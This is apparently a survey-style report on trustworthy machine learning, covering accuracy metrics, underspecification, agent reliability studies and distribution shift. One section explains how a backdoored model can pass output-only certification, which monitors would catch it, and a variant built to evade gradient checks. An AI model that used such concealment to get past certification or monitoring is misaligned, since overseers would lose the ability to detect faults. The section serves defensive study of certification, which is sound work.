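# Trustworthy machine learning: distribution shift, uncertainty, noisy data, explanation and accountable deployment

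## What test accuracy measures and where trustworthy machine learning came from

Trustworthy machine learning is the study of whether people can rely on a model in use, not just how often it is right on a test. Researchers study how a model performs when the data change, whether its stated uncertainty is correct, how much errors in the data harm its performance, and whether anyone can accurately explain its decisions. Many also include fairness, privacy and security in the field. These questions matter most where a wrong answer can do serious harm, as in medicine, lending, hiring and the courts, and lawmakers have begun to impose legal duties related to them.

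Work on trustworthy machine learning starts from test accuracy, the standard measure of a model's quality.

### Supervised learning and the test set

Most of the research concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that include the right answer. Each example pairs an input, x, with a label, y. Kush Varshney of IBM Research uses credit scoring as an example in *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the student magazine XRDS (2019). There, x holds an applicant's income, education and occupation, and y records whether the applicant defaulted on the loan three years later. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers called parameters, θ. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, typically returns a probability for each possible label, such as 0.8 for "repays" and 0.2 for "defaults".

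Training means choosing θ. The developer first picks a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on how bad an output is, given the true label. An algorithm then searches for the parameters that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, write this procedure, empirical risk minimisation, as

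$$\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)$$

A common loss for classifiers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30, about twenty-two times as large. The formula does not take into account why an input has its label, so the model can use any pattern that lowers the average loss.

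A flexible enough model can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so developers hold back part of the labelled data as a test set. Test accuracy is the share of test examples for which the trained model's most probable label matches the true one.

Test accuracy carries over to future cases only if the training, test and future cases are all drawn independently from one probability distribution. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Measured accuracy then differs from the model's chance of being right on the next patient only because of which patients happened to be drawn for the test set. For an accuracy a measured on m test cases, the standard error is √(a(1−a)/m). With 90% accuracy on 1,000 cases, the standard error is just under one percentage point, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%.

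For that calculation to estimate future accuracy, the test cases must resemble the future ones, and the model must not have seen them already. The calculation does not use the training data, but if those data resemble the future cases, there is reason to expect high accuracy. If the test patients come from one hospital and the future patients from another, the calculation still gives an interval, but it describes accuracy on the first hospital's patients.

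Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes the assumption explicit using notation from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. There, M ⊨ P means that the system M has the property P. For a learned model, Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data, including data the model has not yet processed. A proof need not cover every possible D, because a model is only meant to work for some distributions. Someone has to specify which ones, and their assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones that went into building the model. To avoid this circularity, Wing suggests checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a specification small enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who calls a model robust must specify what it is robust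 against.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Even when the i.i.d. assumption holds, accuracy mixes together errors of very different kinds. Take an invented hospital model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. One patient in ten has the disease. The model flags 90% of the ill patients and clears 90% of the healthy ones. Compare it with a rule that ignores the X-ray and calls everyone healthy, on 1,000 patients:

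| | Pneumonia model | "Everyone is healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Healthy patients cleared, out of 900 | 810 | 900 |
| Correct answers, out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both have an accuracy of 90%. The rule finds nobody.

Two other measures separate them. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. The pneumonia model scores 90% on each, while the rule has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common the disease is. If π is the share of patients who are ill,

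accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

With π at 0.1, specificity carries nine times the weight of sensitivity, which is how a useless rule can tie with a useful model. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises organisations to break the overall figure down in this way in its guidance *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*

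Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold the hospital chooses, which is how high the model's predicted probability must be to flag a patient. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

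The rule that calls everyone healthy gives every patient the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. If the pneumonia model output only a yes or a no, the ill patient would score higher in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and tie in 18%, for an AUROC of 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. Graded probabilities could give a different figure. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability the model outputs would leave its AUROC unchanged, even if the original probabilities were correct and the new ones were badly wrong.

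### How the field got its name

The word "trustworthy" came to machine learning from the study of ordinary software. Wing traces it to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report of the US National Academies, and to the "Trustworthy Computing" memo that Bill Gates sent to Microsoft employees in January 2002. Over two decades, "trustworthy computing" came to mean reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. Wing argued that AI also requires accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability, ethics and "others, yet to be identified", and the list has since grown.

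In Europe, the word "trustworthy" came into use through AI policy. The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), an advisory panel to the European Commission, used the phrase "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" in its draft guidelines of December 2018. The panel had commercial as well as ethical aims, since it expected an ethical approach to win users' trust and so speed the adoption of AI. It received more than 500 public comments on the draft and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trustworthy AI system should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements, including human oversight and environmental well-being. A checklist for developers followed in July 2020.

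*The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's response to a technology, and a technology is trustworthy if it has properties that justify that response. People may trust a technology that lacks these properties or distrust one that has them. They may also use a system they distrust because they see no alternative. The research described here is almost entirely about the properties.

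Machine learning researchers took up the term at about the same time. Varshney's XRDS article compared the state of the field with the food industry of the 1870s, when H. J. Heinz sold horseradish in clear glass while competitors hid adulterated goods in dark jars. The article likened training data to ingredients, interpretable models to clear glass, and standardised fact sheets about each system to food labels. The following year, "Trustworthy Machine Learning" was one of seven topics in the call for papers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) dates the topic's presence in the call from then. The ICML call for 2019 had no list of topics, so the listing does not show that the research was new, although it is often taken as the point where the subject became official.

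### Which properties count

From the start, people have used the term "trustworthy machine learning" to cover different topics. The 2020 conference call listed accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness under the heading. By 2026 ICML had dropped accountability from the examples and added reliability, interpretability and safety. Two surveys from 2021 share a main title but differ in scope. *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* includes reproducibility, whereas *Trustworthy AI: A Computational Perspective* has environmental well-being among its six dimensions.

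Varshney's answer draws on research about trust between people. The publisher's description of Varshney's *Trust in Machine Learning* lists accuracy, reliability, openness and selflessness as four principles that hold for both humans and machines. In a 2022 talk for IBM Research, Varshney said that reliability covers performance when the data distribution changes, fairness, and resistance to deliberate attack. Openness covers explanation, transparency, the communication of uncertainty and alignment with human values. The description of Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a book from the same year, begins with the sentence "Accuracy is not enough", referring to systems with serious consequences.

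The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approached trustworthy AI as risk management in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists seven characteristics, with "valid and reliable" drawn as the base for the others. It asks organisations to pair every accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use, which in effect asks them to justify the i.i.d. assumption. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and the revision was still under way in 2026. NIST's current definition of fairness mentions equity, so the revision could change the characteristics themselves.

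Mucsányi and colleagues wrote their textbook for a course at the University of Tübingen. Its scope is narrower, covering generalisation beyond the training distribution, explanation, uncertainty, and how to evaluate all three. They leave out fairness, privacy and security, abuse of AI tools, environmental impact and governance, though they call these core parts of the subject. The topics they keep share a shift in focus from *what* a model predicts to *how* it gets there, meaning which cues in the input it uses. They concede that inputs and labels alone may not be enough to recover those cues.

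*Trustworthy Machine Learning: From Data to Models* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2025) begins with the training data instead. The survey covers wrong or noisy data, classes with very few examples, data from other distributions, and inputs an attacker has altered to cause errors. It then discusses privacy, security, and the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, including their invented facts and their vulnerability to prompts that defeat safeguards.

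The table compares the six headline lists. A dash means the list omits that property, though the same authors may discuss it elsewhere.

| Property | European Commission panel, 2019 | ICML, 2020 | IBM Research talk (Varshney), 2022 | NIST, 2023 | Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023 | Han and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour under shift | as robustness | as robustness | yes | yes | yes | yes |
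| Uncertainty | — | — | yes | — | yes | — |
| Noisy or contaminated data | data quality | — | attacks only | attacks only | — | yes |
| Explanation | yes | — | yes | yes | yes | — |
| Fairness | yes | yes | yes | yes | left out | — |
| Privacy | yes | yes | — | yes | left out | yes |
| Accountability or governance | yes | yes | — | yes | left out | — |

Robustness is the only property on every list. Uncertainty is on only two, although a doctor or a judge would want to know about it first. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, calls uncertainty's role in trustworthy AI important but often overlooked. Some of the gap may come from how the lists are organised, since a blogger's summary of the EU text, *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), places the display of confidence levels under accuracy. Policy bodies list fairness and accountability, but the two technical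 works at the right of the table do not. The meaning of "trustworthy" is still disputed, and ICML's *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026), a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, was subtitled "What Counts As Trustworthy?"

The sections below cover four of these properties: behaviour under shift, uncertainty, noisy data and explanation. They then cover accountable deployment, which concerns who must check a system and answer for it once it is in use. Fairness and privacy have large literatures of their own, so this report discusses them only where they affect those subjects.

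## Why accuracy alone does not show that a model can be trusted

People disagree about the word "trustworthy" partly because they confuse trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is behaviour, and with the properties that would justify trust. A radiologist relies on the pneumonia model when she acts on its answer, but she might trust the model and still read every X-ray.

### Trust and mere reliance

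Measuring trust can lead to different conclusions than measuring reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, cites an experiment in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats "reliance without trust" as a distinct case and takes it as a sign that trust and reliance are separate.

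Behaviour is also an imperfect measure. If a doctor and a model both answer "pneumonia", the record doesn't show whether the doctor followed the model or would have given that answer anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises this problem and argues for studying appropriate reliance, meaning reliance on the advice when it is correct.

Some philosophers object that people can only rely on machines, never trust them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports their reason, which is that machines lack the motives and commitments that trust requires. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) reviews three accounts of those requirements. For Annette Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill rather than on their dependable habits. Karen Jones adds the expectation that the person will respond well to the thought that you are counting on them. Russell Hardin requires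 a belief that the other person's interests include your own. The pneumonia model meets none of these conditions. Its behaviour may be dependable, but it has no goodwill and cannot betray anyone. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) mentions a harsher complaint, that talk of trustworthy AI is a marketing ploy by industry and politicians.

Most of the technical research can accept the philosophical objection and carry on, because it needs to establish when a hospital would be justified in relying on a model. People can ask the same about a thermometer, and the answer does not depend on the model having goodwill. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* keeps the word "trust" but uses it in a broader sense, partly because people do so in everyday speech. It acknowledges that the word may lead people to think of machines as human. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* finds "reliance" less awkward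 but criticizes the link between trustworthy AI and reliance as not well defined.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim that a system is reliable is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. For the pneumonia model, a hospital would have to decide whether a missed case and a false alarm both count as failures, list the patients and X-ray machines the claim covers, and keep test results and records from use. The evidence would no longer be valid if the hospital changed the machines. In their view, average accuracy on a benchmark measures a system's capability rather than its reliability.

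The philosophers' point about goodwill does apply to the people behind a model, who have motives. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from two AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). They screened 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that did substantial work on it. "Justified reliance" was one of seven themes they found in the definitions. Of the properties in an international standard on trustworthiness, transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, robustness in four and reliability in three.

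Mehrotra and colleagues argue that the definitions leave out who sets the criteria and whose harms count. They also find too little attention to regulation, corporate governance and market incentives, and to how trust erodes or recovers after a system fails. In criminal justice, for example, an accurate system may still lack legitimacy if the procedure around it is unfair. They also criticize researchers for measuring users' trust when they mean to measure trustworthiness. They doubt that companies can close the gap between the two, since a company loses sales by telling customers to trust its product less. Of the 43 papers reviewed, 34 did not explicitly check whether their measures or claims were valid (the review's discussion gives this as "nearly half", which does not match its count).

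These counts come from two ethics conferences and would look different at a technical meeting such as ICML, but the complaint about what is missing applies there too. A hospital could have excellent evidence that the pneumonia model works on its patients without having asked them whether they wanted it. The technical argument about accuracy is about the narrower question of whether a good test result is enough evidence that the model will do its job.

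### Equal accuracy, different features

The argument that it is not enough has three premises:

1. Models with equal test accuracy can use different features of the input.
2. The conditions in which people use a model differ from the conditions of the test.
3. Test accuracy does not show which of the equally accurate models will fail in the new conditions.

If all three hold, high test accuracy alone does not justify relying on a particular model. A model with poor test accuracy is still a poor model, and if future cases came from the same distribution as the test cases, it would not matter for accuracy which features the model used.

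Mucsányi and colleagues use photographs of cars to illustrate the difference between what a model predicts and how it reaches that prediction. The body of the car is a cue that works anywhere. A highway in the background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings where people use the model. Ordinary training does not stop a model from using the highway. If most of the cars in both the training and test photographs are on highways, a model that uses this cue will also do well on the test.

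The pneumonia example can show how large the damage might be. Suppose that Hospital A uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to walk, and that the machine prints a small marker on the image. The marker appears on the images of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. One model uses the appearance of the lungs and, as before, correctly classifies 90% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of those without it. A second model uses only the marker, so it also classifies 90% of each group correctly. On Hospital A's test set, the two models have the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

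Two other hospitals then use both models, and one patient in ten at each is again ill. Hospital B uses portable machines for every patient, and Hospital C has none.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung model, accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Marker model, accuracy | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Marker model, share of ill patients flagged | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The marker model flags every patient at Hospital B and none at Hospital C. Its accuracy at Hospital C is 90%, even though it misses every sick patient there, just like the rule that labels everyone healthy.

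Such differences between hospitals are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it receives in use. Some shifts occur because using the model changes the workflow. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for diagnosing skin lesions that depended strongly on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. In use, the model would help doctors make that judgement, so they could not be expected to have drawn the marks yet.

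### Underspecification

In the ink example, the problem lies in the data. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so the model with the best test accuracy has to use them. Every developer who trains on those photographs should expect the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, which can occur even when the image contains all the information a good model needs. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on test data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices, such as the random initial values of the parameters, determine which of those models the developer gets.

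They begin with a model of an epidemic that has only two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections I changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

so the early case counts reveal β − 1/D but not β or D. Take β = 0.2 with D = 10, or β = 0.6 with D = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day and fit the early data equally well. By the standard formula for this kind of model, the first pair predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 1.5%. More precise counts from the same early weeks would hardly help anyone choose between them. Epidemiologists bring in outside knowledge instead, such as how long patients shed the virus.

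D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in a neural network, which has millions of unknowns. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on versions with severe artificial corruptions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

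| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The 50 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. Their accuracy varied over twenty times as much on pixelated ones, where a model two standard deviations above the mean would beat a model two standard deviations below it by almost ten points. Within this group, accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which models would do best on corrupted ones. Models with similar overall scores also gave different answers. Two models picked at random disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images, and the second figure is higher partly because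 ObjectNet covers harder classes.

The medical results are closer to the pneumonia example. The researchers fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random initialisation, and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. AUROC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set, by more than chance would easily explain (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct) on all four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one. In a similar study of skin conditions, accuracy varied more between models for some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain the difference for most of those types.

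Simple linear models have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores that predict the pressure inside the eye from a person's genes, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The scores did about equally well on British patients. When the researchers ranked them by accuracy on British patients and again on patients the study classed as "non-British", the two rankings had a correlation of 0.135, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

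Language models with similar test scores also differed in their gender stereotypes. The team trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated jobs with women and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who looked only at the test score could not tell where in that range a model fell.

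These experiments give good support to the premise that test accuracy does not identify the model that will fail. However, most of the accuracy lost on pixelated images was common to all 50 models. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, while the choice of seed changed a model's accuracy by only a few. The researchers also deliberately kept test accuracy nearly constant across the models. Among models that differ widely in test accuracy, the more accurate ones usually do better on shifted data too, as discussed under performance when the data change. Test accuracy is therefore a better guide for choosing between a good model and a mediocre one than between two good ones.

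A developer who retrains a model and gets the same score cannot assume that the new version will behave like the old one. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) treats retrained models as copies of an original and defines four grades of trustworthy copy, based on how many of the original's outputs the copy preserves and how closely.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a specific behaviour that the hospital needs but the ordinary test does not cover. For the pneumonia model, someone could compute accuracy separately for images with and without the portable machine's marker, test the model on X-rays from another hospital, or erase the marker from an image and see whether the answer changes. Any of these tests could expose a model that relies on the marker, but someone has to think of checking the marker, or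 at least of trying another hospital.

### A proof that accuracy can miss a compromised model

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) present a theorem about certification, the testing that precedes a model's use. It states that two models can agree on every quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of inputs, labels and model outputs during certification, yet differ greatly once in use. These quantities include accuracy, AUROC, calibration and the coverage of prediction sets, which is how often a set of possible labels contains the true one.

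The construction is short. Let the input include a component v that is zero in every case that can occur during certification. The sound model, f, gives v no weight. The compromised model, f′, is identical except that it gives v a weight W. If s is the score each model computes before deciding on a label, then

$$s_{f'}(x) = s_f(x) + W \cdot v(x)$$

During certification v is zero, so the last term vanishes and the two models give the same output for every input. No test on those outputs can tell them apart, no matter how many cases it uses. In use, v is sometimes 1, and then the score of f′ is off by W, which changes the label if W is large enough.

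For the pneumonia model, v could be a tag that a new make of scanner adds to its images. The certifying hospital has no such scanner, but another hospital uses one for half of its 1,000 patients, regardless of whether they are ill. The sound model ignores the tag and classifies 900 patients correctly. The compromised model has a large positive W, so it flags everyone with the tag. It is right about only 50 of the 500 tagged patients, the ones who are ill, and about 450 of the other 500. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, although it passed the same certification with the same 90% accuracy. In a case they constructed, Shakhovska and colleagues measured accuracies in use of 82% and 41% for two models whose predictions had been identical to the last digit.

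The paper distinguishes the two by how sensitive each score is to each part of the input. This sensitivity is the gradient, the rate at which the score would change if that part changed. The gradient for v is zero in f and W in f′, even while v itself stays at zero. Explanation fidelity is the paper's term for how a model's overall pattern of sensitivities compares with that of a reference model. Under the theorem, the gap in fidelity can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the gap in accuracy can be anything below 50 percentage points.

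The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist. It does not show that they are common, and the authors say so, calling their construction an "existence witness". They do argue that it resembles real problems: a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training), a spurious feature that is rare in the training data, or a sensor that becomes active only in unusual conditions. They also prove a version in which v varies slightly during certification instead of staying at exactly zero. In their check of that version, prediction-set coverage differed by less than half a percentage point between the two models, while the gap in fidelity stayed near 0.4. How often deployed models contain anything of this kind is an empirical matter. (The paper's experiments on models under stress belong with the conflicts between the properties.)

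The theorem does not apply to several kinds of monitor. Some inspect the model's internals, such as its gradients or activations, or trace how training examples influenced it. Others check the inputs that arrive during use, when v is no longer always zero. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that anyone certifying a model before use needs access to its internals. If a vendor offers only an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs, they say, certification against this kind of failure has to be done somewhere with more access, such as in an audit at the vendor's premises.

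That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. A tester with access only to the vendor's interface could add the tag to a few X-rays and see whether the answers change. This is one of the stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues recommend, and the theorem does not rule it out, because the altered images do not come from the certification distribution. In practice, though, the tester has to guess which change to try, because an image with a million pixels can be altered in far too many ways to test them all.

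Checking gradients can also miss the fault. Suppose f′ adds W × max(0, v − ½) to the score instead of W × v. Wherever v is zero, this term and its gradient are both zero, so f′ matches f in both its predictions and its gradients. But when v is 1, the two scores differ by W/2. To find the difference, someone would have to inspect the weights or try an input with the tag.

### Whether more capable models are more reliable

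Many of the models in these experiments are small or old, and the problem might be expected to fade as models improve, since a model that never made a mistake would be reliable by any standard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this expectation on AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a database. An agent may complete a task once and fail at the same task the next time, a problem that rarely arises with an ordinary image classifier. Once trained, the pneumonia model will normally give the same answer every time it is given the same X-ray.

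A team at Princeton University used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent, after it finished, how confident it was.

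The twelve metrics computed from these results are meant to capture what average accuracy misses. One of them measures how consistent an agent's outcomes are. If p̂ is the share of the five runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the score for that task is (2p̂ − 1)², and the overall score is the average over all tasks. Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time and score very differently. An agent that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in three of the five runs on every task scores 0.04. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it cannot do, but there is no set of tasks it could safely give the second.

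| Property | Metric | What Rabanser and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs | Low across all models; no dependable improvement on both benchmarks |
| | Same mix of actions | Much higher than for the order of actions |
| | Same order of actions | Varied from run to run |
| | Similar cost and effort | Varied widely, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Tools that fail | Most models near the maximum |
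| | Changed data formats and tool interfaces | Most models near the maximum |
| | Reworded instructions | Large differences between models; modest gains in the latest |
| Predictability | Calibration | Noticeably better in recent models |
| | Discrimination (whether confidence separates successes from failures) | Better on τ-bench; flat on GAIA, and worse in some of the latest models |
| | Brier score (based on the squared error of the stated confidence) | Reflects both calibration and discrimination; used as the overall score for predictability |
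| Safety | Compliance with rules | Far fewer violations in recent models |
| | Severity of violations | Mostly low to moderate; severe ones rare |

Overall reliability rose only a little over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The researchers excluded safety metrics from this overall score so that averaging would not hide rare disasters. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often as consistent or more consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

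A model's calibration can improve without its discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures, improving too. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that capability does not make reliability redundant. They accept that perfect accuracy would bring consistency, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Distribution shift is a further reason, because a score of 100% on a benchmark covers only that benchmark's tasks, and an agent with that score can still fail when a request is reworded.

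The paper lists several limits to its study. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the study used only one agent framework for each, so another design might have given different results. A language model judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics or combine them differently. Where possible, the study also set the models' temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, to zero. Agents tuned for the highest accuracy may need a higher setting, so the study may overestimate how reliable such agents can be. With only 26 airline tasks, small differences between models on that benchmark could easily be noise.

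*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

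Some drop was inevitable, because it is harder to be right several times than once. If a model is right 97% of the time and its answers are independent, it gets four in a row right 89% of the time. The lower figure is still the relevant one for anyone who wants to hand over a routine task and stop checking. Each of the top five models solved every family at least once in four tries, so they sometimes failed at things they can do.

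Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason longer helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

The scores on Humanity's First Exam are not estimates of how often models err in everyday use, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, and deliberately chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. The results also give the objection some support, since better models do seem to be more reliable on easy questions. The gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did consistently ranged from 80.1 percentage points down to 7.6, and the top five models were all at the low end. The agent study found much less improvement in reliability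 on longer tasks, where one mistake can spoil the result.

A model's unreliability matters more when no one checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before using it. They argue that the standard for reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy, since an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

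## Performance when the data change

How much a model's accuracy suffers in a new setting, and what its developer can do about it, depends on what has changed.

### Types of shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. It splits into two factors in either of two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

Here $P(Y\mid X)$ is the probability of each label for a given input, and $P(X\mid Y)$ is the distribution of inputs with a given label. Researchers name most types of shift after the factor that changes.

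| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Pneumonia example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | Patients are older, but a given X-ray means what it did before |
| Label | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | Pneumonia becomes rarer, but it looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept | $P(Y\mid X)$ | Sometimes $P(X)$ | Doctors adopt a stricter definition, so the same X-ray gets a different label |
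| Subpopulation | The share of each group | The distribution within each group | More patients come from intensive care |

Covariate shift would not harm a model that had learned $P(Y\mid X)$ exactly, but real models learn it best for the kinds of input most common in their training data. The types of shift also overlap, since a new mix of patients usually changes both the X-rays and the share of people who are ill. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten test datasets, represents the distribution as a mixture, $\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution within group $d$ and $q_d$ is the group's share. In subpopulation shift, the shares change but every group was present in training. Domain generalisation is the problem of handling groups that were absent from training, such as a hospital that supplied no training data.

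Label shift alone can make a model much less useful. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, the pneumonia model raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half its alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, the model's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all still 90%, but it flags 9 of the ill patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

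A hospital that knows the new rate can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds of being ill change by the same factor as the odds in the whole population. The population odds fall from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 99, a factor of 11. An X-ray that used to mean even odds now means odds of 1 to 11, again about 8%.

Real differences between hospitals can be larger than this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it at two other hospital systems, using thresholds that detected about 95% of pneumonia cases at each. At both, the model correctly classified about a fifth of patients without pneumonia as negative. At Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia,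 40.1% of its positive predictions were correct. In Indiana, where the rate was 1.0%, 1.2% were correct. Some of the difference in rates may be concept shift, because Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

### Adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that, unlike these shifts, someone selects because it causes an error. In a common version, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the loss $\ell(f(x+\delta), y)$ without altering any pixel by more than a small amount ε.

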